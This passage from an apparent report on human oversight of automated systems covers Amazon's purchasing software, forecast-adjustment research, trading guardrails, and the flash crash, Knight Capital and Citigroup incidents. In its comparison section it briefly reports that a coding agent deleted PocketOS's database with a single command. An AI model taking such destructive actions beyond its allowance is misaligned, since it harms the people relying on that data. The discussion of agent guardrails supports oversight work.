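Bloomberg's sources said that Amazon increasingly discouraged overrides as the software proved precise. But having to justify every override would deter people even if the software were no better than they were, so a low override rate is poor evidence of accuracy. Amazon does not appear to have published a comparison of the orders people changed with those they left alone.

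### What happened to the buyers

On its blog, Amazon (2020) endorsed Kantrowitz's description of the programme as meant to free people to build new products, not to eliminate jobs. Jeff Wilke, who ran Amazon's consumer business, said that people who had done mundane, repeated tasks could now work on inventions.

Former staff describe a shrinking role for people in purchasing. One, whom Kantrowitz calls Tim, asked at a meeting whether vendor managers should look for other work, and the presenter eventually agreed that the programme would reduce human involvement. Tim later said some product categories had gone from 12 people to three in two years. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, recalled that managers stopped letting buyers decide what to order for big holidays, and thought the software was better at the job.

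These accounts are compatible, because people could stay at Amazon while the purchasing teams lost most of their staff. Kantrowitz looked up former vendor managers on LinkedIn and found that many had become product or program managers elsewhere in the company. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but those layoffs came a decade after the programme began, so they are weak evidence about its effects.

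The remaining vendor managers became "more auditors than doers", according to a second excerpt in TheWrap. Herbrich said that a vendor manager could handle a few hundred products 20 years earlier and now had 10,000 to 100,000. Amazon said these numbers were only an example and that people shouldn't take them at face value. But even with 10,000 products, a manager who spent an entire 40-hour week reviewing them would have about 14 seconds for each.

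### Why purchasing suited automation

Amazon places far too many orders for people to review them all. If someone spent one minute a week on each of 20 million products, the work would take about 8,300 full-time employees. The number of products has since grown, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says the company's forecasting models now process over 400 million items. Most of these decisions are also small, so a review could easily cost more than the mistakes it prevented.

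Sales soon show whether a forecast for a popular product was right, and developers can use the sales records for testing. Herbrich's team tested new formulas on data from the year before, working out what each one would have ordered, and compared the outcome with the record of Amazon's human buyers. The team could therefore find many of a formula's faults before using it to buy anything.

The next order can correct most errors, so approval before each order is less important.

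These conditions don't hold for everything a retailer sells. A toy that arrives after Christmas may have to go into a clearance sale, and a product that sells twice a year gives little feedback. Sales figures can also understate demand, because they leave out customers who found a product out of stock. If software orders too little, it may treat the resulting low sales as low demand and keep ordering too little.

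Amazon has been more cautious with changes to its retail site than with purchase orders. A faulty order usually affects one product, but a faulty change to the checkout page could stop all sales. After problems with the site in early 2026, Amazon told engineers that AI-assisted changes would get more scrutiny. Fortune reports that an executive promised "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of the site.

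### Repairing the inputs

Herbrich said that vendor managers' work had shifted from deciding how many units to buy to finding out which of the software's inputs were wrong. In one case, Amazon's system failed to produce forecasts for some basic clothes, including white socks. Herbrich could not believe it, because few products should be easier to forecast. The data turned out to contain 58,000 different colour categories, many of them the result of misspellings or unusual spellings. Once the team standardised the colours, the forecasts returned to normal.

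A buyer who approved orders one at a time could have noticed the missing forecast and entered a sensible number of socks, but that would have fixed only one product for one week. Correcting the colours was a lasting fix for every product with the same problem.

Garro, Caffrey and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) describe a similar repair in *Supply Chain Planning 2026*. A medical technology company's planning software had the wrong delivery times and factory capacities and an incomplete count of stock, so it planned too much production even when the demand forecast was right. Planners kept overriding it. Within months after the company corrected the data and improved its planning process, the software's estimate of demand had fallen by about $100 million, and customers got their orders as reliably as before.

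However, somebody has to notice the error. A missing forecast for white socks is easy to spot, but a forecast that is 15% too high because of a bad input looks like any other number, especially to buyers who no longer place orders themselves.

### Which changes to a forecast help

Many companies let planners adjust the software's forecasts, so researchers can measure what human judgement adds. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies: a retailer and makers of medicines, food and cleaning products. Each company kept the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales, so the researchers could check whether each adjustment had made the forecast more accurate.

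*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that planners at a food company changed 91% of its forecasts, and that a medicine company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. A retailer with over 26,000 forecasts a week changed only about 8% of them.

An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives detailed results for the three manufacturers. The errors in this table are percentages of actual sales.

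| | Raised forecasts | Lowered forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 4,013 | 3,392 |
| Average error before the change | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Average error after the change | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Median error before the change | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Median error after the change | 17.6% | 15.7% |
| Changes in the wrong direction | 34% | 28% |

Lowering a forecast usually made it more accurate. Raising a forecast reduced the median error slightly, but some planners overshot so badly that the average error grew. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers measured error, since a forecast can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any amount. Fildes and Goodwin think optimism explains much of the rest, because planners who estimate the effect of a sales promotion tend to share their marketing colleagues' enthusiasm.

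Large changes helped more than small ones. Among the smaller half of the manufacturers' upward changes, 45% went in the wrong direction, which is little better than chance. Among the larger half, 26% did. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make a large change only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job.

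Together, the manufacturers' adjustments cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin write that a ban on upward adjustments would have increased the reduction to more than 20 points, but that figure appears to cover only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all the adjusted forecasts, the reduction would be about nine points, which is still much better than 3.6.

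Upward changes by the retailer's planners raised its average forecast error from 32% to 65%. The researchers then learned that the planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is more than the most likely level of sales. Some of their overrides were therefore reasonable as estimates of the stock needed. But the planners called these figures forecasts, so a colleague could easily have misread them.

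Amazon's requirement that people justify overrides looks sensible in light of these findings because it should discourage pointless small changes, but it could also discourage useful ones. A vendor manager who hears about an advertising campaign has information the software lacks, and may still decide that an override isn't worth the trouble of justifying it.

However, a newer study, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), found little evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the software lacked. It analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues, and their adjustments typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products. A statistical correction for the planners' biases improved the adjusted forecasts.

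### Buyers against software at car-parts retailers

A more accurate forecast doesn't always earn more money, so some researchers have measured profit directly. For *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with an American car parts retailer whose software recommended removing slow-selling parts from particular stores. The buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations, and the company wanted to know whether they were right to reject them.

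The researchers had the retailer follow the buyers' decisions in most stores and the software's in the rest, chosen at random. In the main analysis, the split for each part was about 85% to 15%. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. Stock of parts like these turns over only about once a year, so a shorter trial might have shown very little.

Following the buyers reduced profit by 5.77% overall but increased it by more than 23% for parts new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The overall effect was negative because most car parts are not new.

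The researchers attribute this to buyers' private information about new parts. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually goes to the dealer for repairs, so an independent retailer sells few of its parts and the retailer's software has no sales history to learn from. But the manufacturers that supply both the dealers and the retailer can see which parts are selling, and buyers told the researchers that they often talked to suppliers about this. For older parts, the software had years of data and the buyers had little to add.

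*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes a later experiment in which buyers at a spare-parts chain could adjust the software's demand forecast instead of rejecting its decisions. The software then used the adjusted forecast to manage the stock, and profit was 4.92% higher than with automation alone. This fits the idea that people do better when they supply information and leave the calculation to software, but the two experiments covered different decisions, so they are not a direct test of it.

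The study's web appendix sets out when an adjustment makes forecasts more accurate. Let *e* be the software's error and *a* the buyer's adjustment, so that the new error is *e* + *a*. If the adjustments have little effect on the average error, what matters is how widely the errors vary:

variance of (*e* + *a*) = variance of *e* + variance of *a* + 2 × covariance of *e* and *a*

The variance of *a* is the noise that buyers add whenever they change forecasts. The covariance is negative if buyers tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Adjustments help only if twice the covariance is negative and larger in magnitude than the added noise. A buyer with some useful information can therefore make forecasts worse by reacting to too many other things. In the experiment, the buyers added 2,361 units of variance and removed 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,770.

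The appendix also shows which products were worth the buyers' time. It covers 17,476 parts and 24 buyers, and ranks the parts by their total profit margin the year before. The top tenth accounted for 66% of the gain from human adjustments and the top fifth for 97%. Adjustments reduced profit in three of the four lowest tenths. If buyers had worked on only the top 30% of parts, the company would have gained slightly more than it did when they worked on all of them. It could have identified those parts in advance from the previous year's margins.

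Research on pricing has found something similar. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, software prices most products, and managers monitor it and can override it. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, a summary of the results, reports that profits rose when the company blocked the kinds of overrides that tended to do harm. When it blocked all overrides, revenue fell and profit did not change significantly, because the helpful overrides were blocked too.

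### Review by exception

If human attention helps on some orders and is wasted or harmful on others, a company can use review by exception. Software lets routine orders through and sends a planner only those that are unusually large, expensive or uncertain.

Supply Chain Management Review's *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (2026) describes a system of this kind at an unnamed manufacturer of consumer goods. Five days into a month, orders in the company's eastern region were running more than 5% above plan, and there were signs that a competitor had run out of stock. The software revised the forecast for that region and predicted a shortage within 14 days. It then compared several responses and recommended moving 1,000 units from a central warehouse that had too many. A planner received the recommendation with its costs and expected effects, and the move needed the planner's approval.

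The planner was in the loop for the transfer and out of the loop for everything the software did not flag, though the article calls this being on the loop. How well the arrangement works therefore depends on what the software flags. If the software checks for unusual orders by comparing them with a faulty forecast, an order based on the same forecast will look normal.

Review by exception also depends on exceptions being rare. Suppose a retailer places 20,000 orders a day and its software flags 1% of them. At five minutes each, those 200 orders take about 17 hours to review, which is a day's work for two or three planners. If a port closes or customers start to hoard food, and the software flags 40%, the 8,000 flagged orders take about 670 hours, or a day's work for more than 80 planners. The company can hold the orders and risk empty shelves, or let them through with little review when its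 software is least reliable.

Tired reviewers would make this worse. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in forecast meetings tend to adjust the products they see first and accept the later ones with little scrutiny. Planners facing 8,000 flagged orders would probably do the same, so a company should at least list the most valuable orders first.

Changing a shared input is often better than reviewing each order. If a port closure increases delivery times from two weeks to six, a planner can correct the delivery time once and have the software recalculate every order that depends on it. Companies can also set a hard limit on total spending, much as trading firms limit automatic orders in financial markets. Both measures are much easier if the company prepares them before the shock.

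Such shocks are fairly common. In BCG's survey of planning leaders, 70% named volatile demand as one of their three main external challenges in 2025, and 64% named trade and geopolitics.

### How far companies had moved by 2026

Most companies were far behind Amazon in automating their planning. BCG surveyed 181 supply chain and planning leaders in late 2025, and Garro and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous planning "remains an aspiration". More than 70% of the companies had bought advanced planning software, but many planners went back to spreadsheets. Only about one in five leaders named planning automation or AI among the tools that delivered the most value, and 7% named AI agents and generative AI. Dashboards and reports, which leave every decision to people, came first with 74%.

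Survey respondents reported what had been valuable, not what share of orders went out without approval, so their answers can't show exactly how much planning was automatic. Respondents also run planning departments and may be reluctant to describe planners as unnecessary. BCG sells advice on planning projects, so it has a reason to emphasise that companies need more than software. AI has also improved quickly since the survey.

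Still, the obstacles that leaders described were mostly problems such as inconsistent data, recommendations that planners could not interpret, and AI tools that ran alongside the main planning system and were easy to ignore, rather than a lack of advanced software. Even the most advanced companies kept people responsible for complicated or high-impact decisions.

When BCG asked which uses of AI could transform planning, the most popular answer, at 30%, was software that corrects a company's basic product records. Such software might have cleaned up the 58,000 colours in Amazon's records without anyone looking into what had happened to the white socks.

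## Automated trading: limits in place of approval

Amazon's purchasing software places orders without human approval, and the company usually has days or weeks to correct a mistake. Automated trading systems also act without approval, but a firm can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before its staff work out what went wrong. Trading firms and exchanges therefore rely on guardrails to do much of what a reviewer does in slower planning loops.

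### Why nobody approves each order

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange where the fall began, testified that prices there dropped 12.75 points in about half a second just before trading paused. In another account, CME Group noted that a blink takes 0.3 to 0.4 seconds.

The number of orders is as much of an obstacle to human approval as their speed. In 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight would have needed almost 15,000 people to approve them all in that time, at ten seconds per trade.

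The European Union's rules show what people do instead. The EU's main law on financial markets is called MiFID II, and a technical standard known as RTS 6 adds the details for automated trading. Under RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a trading firm must:

- test a new strategy away from the live market, and have a person chosen by senior management authorise its release;
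- set limits beforehand on the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions, and the number of products and exchanges involved;
- monitor its trading as it happens;
- be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately;
- review its systems every year, which includes testing whether they can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months.

People are in the loop when a firm releases a strategy or changes it substantially. They are on the loop while the strategy trades, because they can stop it. They are out of the loop for most individual orders, which reach the exchange before anyone sees them.

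Some firms have a trader authorise orders before they go out. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that these firms must still follow the rules on automated trading if software chose the price, quantity or timing. Those rules include the requirement to have automatic limits.

### The limits an order meets

Suppose a fund wants to buy 100,000 shares that trade at about $50, an order worth $5 million. To avoid pushing up the price, its broker's software splits the order into 1,000 orders of 100 shares and sends them over the afternoon.

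The firm sending the orders applies the first limits. If someone types $500 instead of $50, a price collar rejects the order because the price is too far from the market. If someone asks for 10 million shares, a volume limit rejects the order. RTS 6 also requires limits on order value, on the number of messages the firm sends, and on how often a strategy can repeat.

Checking the smaller orders one at a time is not enough. If a bug stops the software from recording that it has already bought 100,000 shares, it may keep sending orders for 100 more, and each will pass the checks on price and size. An exposure limit can catch this error because it applies to the firm's total position.

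In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule on such limits. According to *Rule 15c3-5*, an SEC guide for small firms, brokers must have controls to stop orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be mistakes. The broker must control these limits directly. The SEC meant the rule to end "naked" access, in which customers traded through a broker's connection to an exchange without the broker's checks.

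If a faulty strategy gets past these limits, the firm can use its off switch, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality". ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the firm's orders at once, or any group of them, though the switch need not be one button connected to every system. The firm also has to know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so that it can stop one faulty strategy without stopping everything. The switch cancels only unfilled orders, so if the software has already bought 300,000 shares, the firm still owns them.

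The exchange's limits apply to everyone who trades there. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* describes the US system, limit up-limit down, which prevents anyone from trading a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $50 and the band is 5%, trades must take place between $47.50 and $52.50. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The pause gives people some time to find out whether there is news about the company or a fault in someone's software.

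The whole US market also pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two pauses apply only before 3:25 p.m. If the fall reaches 20%, the market closes for the day. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have their own arrangements for managing volatility, suspending access and cancelling trades.

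The last guardrail is to cancel trades made at clearly wrong prices. Few other planning loops have anything like it, because a purchase order or a missile strike can't be declared void once someone has carried it out. Cancellation can also harm traders who relied on the cancelled trades.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Investors were already nervous that day about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The company, which officials identified to the New York Times as Waddell & Reed, was selling to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned.

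The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Volume can be a misleading guide to how much a market can absorb. In a hypothetical example, 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. Fast automated traders buy some of these and quickly resell them to one another, which raises the volume to 60,000. The program then sells 5,400, although no new buyers want to keep them.

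On 6 May, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded over 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but added only about 200 to their holdings. One company's selling program sped up as trading volume rose, and the price of the E-Mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The company had made a similar sale before, using manual trading and algorithms that considered price, time and volume. In that earlier sale, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

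CME Group objected to the emphasis on this sale, which it described as hundreds of smaller orders that were part of a genuine strategy to reduce risk. The SEC's Gregg Berman replied to this kind of objection in his speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010). He acknowledged that the individual sales did not coincide with all the price movements, but said that the large order changed how other traders behaved and that the effect took several minutes to spread through the market.

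A limit on order size would have helped only if it had blocked a sale the company intended to make. The fault was in the plan. Although people had no time to question the algorithm's individual orders, they had time before 2:32 to question its settings, and the company could have found the fault by asking what the program would do if prices fell 5% in a few minutes.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. By then, buyers' outstanding orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise. The selling program ran for about six more minutes and sold more than half of its contracts as prices recovered. The pause therefore seems to have helped by bringing buyers back rather than by stopping the largest seller, though one event can't prove what would have happened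 without it. The regulators' staffs wrote in the report's list of lessons that a pause can give people time to reassess and algorithms time to reset, though five seconds is probably long enough only for the algorithms.

The market for individual shares then had its own crisis. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically because prices had moved so far, and people had to decide whether to restart them. They didn't know whether the prices were real or a data error. Many firms withdrew from the market, while some went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares because volume had risen almost tenfold.

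Each firm had a good reason to stop, but together they left almost nobody to buy. Berman noted that when shares in the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble were down 23%, there was not about $25 million available in the whole market to buy them. Within a minute they were down 36%, and over the next five minutes they rose by more than a quarter. Some other shares traded for a penny, because the only offers left were placeholder prices that nobody expected to use. Berman compared the firms' uncoordinated pauses to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and blocking the view, which would be clear if everyone sat or everyone stood.

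After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Someone who had sold a $50 share for $19 got it back, but someone who had sold it for $21 did not. The possibility of cancellation had made the crisis worse. Some firms told investigators that before trading again, they weighed the risk that exchanges might cancel one side of their trades and leave them with unwanted positions.

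US regulators responded by making the pauses apply to all firms. Within months, the SEC had approved a trial, covering a set of large companies, that paused trading in a company's shares if their price moved 10% in five minutes. A later rule, limit up-limit down, prevents trades outside a set price band, so exchanges should have fewer trades to cancel. At the worst point on 6 May, the main share indices were down roughly 9% or more, a drop that would now also trigger the 7% halt for the whole market.

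### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its failure to a series of small mistakes:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
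3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server and switched Power Peg on. Without its counter, it kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were complete.

The server received 212 customer orders and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million.

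A person could easily have approved the 212 customer orders, but it would not have helped, because the orders were legitimate and the software mishandled them afterwards.

Knight had a chance to find the fault before it lost any money. From about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff with the error "Power Peg disabled". The message mentioned a function that Knight had not used for nine years, which should have seemed odd to anyone who knew the system. But Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. As with the analyst's note about the school in Minab, the evidence did not reach anyone who would act on it.

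Knight's price limit didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. A limit on the size of each order would have helped little, since the average trade was only about 100 shares. An exposure limit would have been the most useful guardrail. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it did not stop the orders.

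A rough calculation shows how much a connected limit could have saved:

- total position: $3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion
- average growth: $6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds = about $2.5 million per second
- time to reach $2 million: less than one second
- loss at the same rate: $460 million / $6.65 billion × $2 million = about $140,000

The position did not grow at a constant rate, and the account held other trades. But even if the limit had taken a minute to take effect, Knight would have lost around $10 million instead of $460 million.

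Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened, so people were on the loop the whole time. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high. Knight also had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to diagnose the problem while the software kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too and made the problem worse. If Knight had told staff to disconnect first and investigate afterwards, they could have stopped the losses without understanding the cause.

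Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for about a year. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm met the rule, but had not considered what would happen if the software that sent orders malfunctioned. The rule also requires the chief executive to certify the controls each year. Knight's chief executive signed a statement without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it did not certify them. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar error. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

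### What ESMA asked for in 2026

In 2022, a mistaken Citigroup order got past warnings that a trader could dismiss and caused a flash crash in Nordic shares. Two years later, ESMA and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls. Most firms had them, but the controls varied widely and were not always robust. ESMA's briefing of February 2026 sets out what supervisors should expect. The briefing is not binding, but it interprets binding rules. The Central Bank of Ireland publicised it in April in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

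The briefing distinguishes between hard blocks (hard limits) and soft blocks (soft warnings), and firms must have hard blocks. ESMA writes that a limit a trader or trading desk can override is not a hard block, and that traders should not be able to get around one by splitting an order. Before changing a hard block, a firm should review its settings with risk and compliance staff. The people who want a particular trade therefore can't remove the limit on their own, and the review takes place away from the pressure to complete the order.

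Soft blocks are optional but strongly recommended. They should have lower thresholds, and ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step to dismiss one, such as entering the order again. This slows the trader down and may reveal a typing error, but a trader who believes the order is right could still enter the same mistake twice.

Several of ESMA's other expectations address faults like those at Knight. Firms should apply limits to the original order, to each smaller order it is split into, and to the running total of those smaller orders, so that software stuck in a loop can't keep buying. They should test pre-trade controls before using them, after major changes, and after any event that suggests the controls aren't working. They should record how often each control is triggered, because a limit that is never triggered may be too loose, although these records can't be used to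 calculate a catch rate.

ESMA also expects both the trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff independent of that trader to monitor trading in real time. It doesn't consider the head of the trading desk independent enough for the risk role, and it doesn't think an IT department has the powers and tools to challenge a trader.

Some firms now use AI to generate the signals that direct conventional trading software, often without human intervention. ESMA asks these firms to consider the full range of signals the AI could produce when they set their limits, and to be able to explain how the AI affects trading decisions. Anticipating the full range may be hard, because a model can respond to unfamiliar market conditions in ways that no test revealed. A hard limit works even if nobody can explain the order. For example, a cap on order size can block an order for 10 million shares whether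 a neural network or a typing error produced it.

ESMA lists retraining a machine learning model among the changes that should lead firms to consider retesting an algorithm. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. The risk is greater with models that firms update often, since each new version may look almost the same as the last.

The EU's AI Act does not currently treat AI trading as high-risk, the category with the strictest duties for permitted systems. The list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year, so this could change.

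### How far the comparison holds

Automated trading shows that an organisation can keep some control without approving each action. But the method depends on conditions that only partly hold in other planning loops.

| | Financial markets | Retail purchasing | Coding agents | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable limits | Price, size and exposure | Units and spending | Spending and files changed, but not how much a file matters | Number and location of strikes, but not their full harm |
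| Standard orders | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Feedback on errors | Often seconds or minutes | Days to months | Seconds for a failed test, much longer for a leaked password | Sometimes days or longer |
| Outside body that can halt everyone | Yes | No | No | No |

Retail purchasing is the closest to trading. An order has a product, a quantity and a price, so software can easily compare it with a limit, and a company can cap its total spending. Feedback is slower than in trading, so the cap has to be stricter. Retail has no outside body that can halt everyone's orders, but this matters less than it would in trading, because one shop's mistaken order for detergent doesn't make every other shop order it within seconds.

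Checking the quantity in a trading order doesn't require information about why someone wants the shares. Coding agents don't use standard orders, so a check has to work out what a command will affect, as Claude Code's auto mode tries to do. This is much less reliable than comparing two numbers. Coding agents also have no common exchange that all their actions must pass through. A cloud company could suspend one customer's access, and an AI company could switch off its own model, but neither could stop every agent at once.

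A general halt in a market stops everyone, so nobody can trade ahead of the others. No authority can halt both sides of a war when something seems wrong, and a commander who pauses alone may give the enemy time to attack. This is a strong argument for speed when missiles are already in the air, but a much weaker one when the target is a fixed site such as the one in Minab, where the strike could have waited another day.

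Loss limits are the hardest guardrail to transfer to other fields. A trading firm can add up its gains and losses in money, update the total every second and stop trading at a preset figure. This works well when damage builds up in many small steps, as it did in Knight's 4 million trades. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database did most of the damage with a single command, and two missiles destroyed the school in Minab. A limit on total harm would have taken effect too late in both cases.

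Money also makes different losses comparable. A firm can reasonably decide to risk $2 million, because it can earn the money back or compensate a customer. A commander can't set a limit on children killed by mistake in the same way, and people might treat any number as permission to reach it. Military planners estimate civilian harm before a strike, but if the database labels a school as a naval base, the estimate will be wrong too, and it may take days after the strike to learn who died.

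Even in markets, a firm's loss limit measures only its own losses. Knight's trades moved prices for other investors, some of whom paid more or received less as a result. Similarly, a retailer's spending cap doesn't measure the harm to a customer who can't buy medicine because the software ordered too little.

Where people can't limit the harm itself, they can set hard limits on the conditions under which software may act. This could mean giving a coding agent an access key that can't delete live data, or rejecting any military target that nobody has checked against recent images. Similarly, ESMA's examples of useful controls for trading include warnings about old data feeds. Knight had a problem with old data in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. The error cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that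 system but did not check whether others could fail in similar ways.

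## Citigroup's mistaken order of 2022: warnings a trader could dismiss

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created orders to sell $444 billion of them. Hard limits in Citigroup's software stopped more than half of that amount, but the trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest.

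The incident is evidence about warnings and confirmation screens, but weak evidence about how well people judge plans drafted by AI, because a person made the mistake and software stopped most of it. The trader was also checking their own order, which may be harder than checking someone else's.

The order was investigated by two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety and soundness of large firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the morning almost minute by minute.

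### A number in the wrong field

A client had asked to sell futures on a global share index. The trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so the trader set out to offset part of that risk by selling European shares. The trader planned to start with a $58 million basket (a group of orders sent together) covering 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The spreadsheet tool for building such a basket was not working, so at 8:54 the trader entered the basket directly into the order-entry system, which had one field for its value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, which made the basket more than 7,600 times too large.

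The trader then checked the basket's value. The field they looked at normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index's price at the previous close, but the price feed was unavailable, and the software used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected number, so the trader continued. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

The check failed because the figure was the trader's own entry with a minus sign. The reviewers who missed the school in Minab had a similar problem because they relied on the same outdated record as the people who chose the target. If the software had left the field blank when it had no price, the trader would have had a reason to look elsewhere.

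### 711 messages and two buttons

At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warning messages in a single list, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of the messages reported hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. Reading the whole list at one second per message would have taken about 12 minutes. The window let the trader choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling down, and the trader chose to override.

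The most important warning was at the bottom of the list. The system had a soft limit of $100 million on a basket's total value, or "wave notional", and this basket was 4,440 times that limit. But the warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". A trader who read all 711 messages would not have found the total in them.

The length of the list of warnings was a clue that the order was wrong. Most of the soft warnings concerned individual orders worth more than $50 million or larger than 30% of a stock's normal daily trading volume. The orders in a $58 million basket of 349 stocks would have averaged about $166,000, so the correct basket should have triggered few, if any, of these warnings.

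However, traders on this desk were used to seeing the warning window. In November 2020 a trader there closed it without realising that a software update had put unwanted price limits on a basket. That mistake cost little, but the trader said the window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. The law firm Linklaters suggests in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* that the window's design may have trained traders to dismiss warnings.

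Doctors have the same problem with drug alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that doctors override more than 90% of alerts in some settings, and that false alarms can make overriding a habit. Still, *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of research, cites an association between drug alerts and a 22% fall in prescribing errors.

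Citigroup could have looked for this habit in its own records. If traders were overriding almost every warning, the warnings were probably of little use. But in August 2020 its internal auditors reported that managers of share trading in the region were not monitoring whether traders' overrides in this order-entry system were appropriate.

After the trader overrode the warnings, a "Final Trade Confirmation" window showed the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. This screen was much easier to read than the list, and the total was plainly absurd, but the trader clicked "OK". The regulators do not explain why, but the trader had just seen the expected 58 million and may have treated the last window as a formality.

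A better confirmation screen might ask the trader to type the intended total in dollars. This trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and the software could have rejected the basket because its total did not match. Clicking to confirm a displayed total gives the software no information about what the trader intended.

### From $444 billion to $1.4 billion

The orders then went to Citigroup's algorithmic trading system. The FCA's figures show what happened to the basket:

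| | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits in the order-entry system stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

According to the FCA's press release, controls blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through. The $255 billion includes seven orders that the trading system rejected because of missing data and closed markets. The $248 billion figure excludes them, so it is more useful for judging the hard limits. The PRA counts 65 hard-block messages for 58 stopped orders, presumably because some orders broke two limits, one on value and one on the number of shares.

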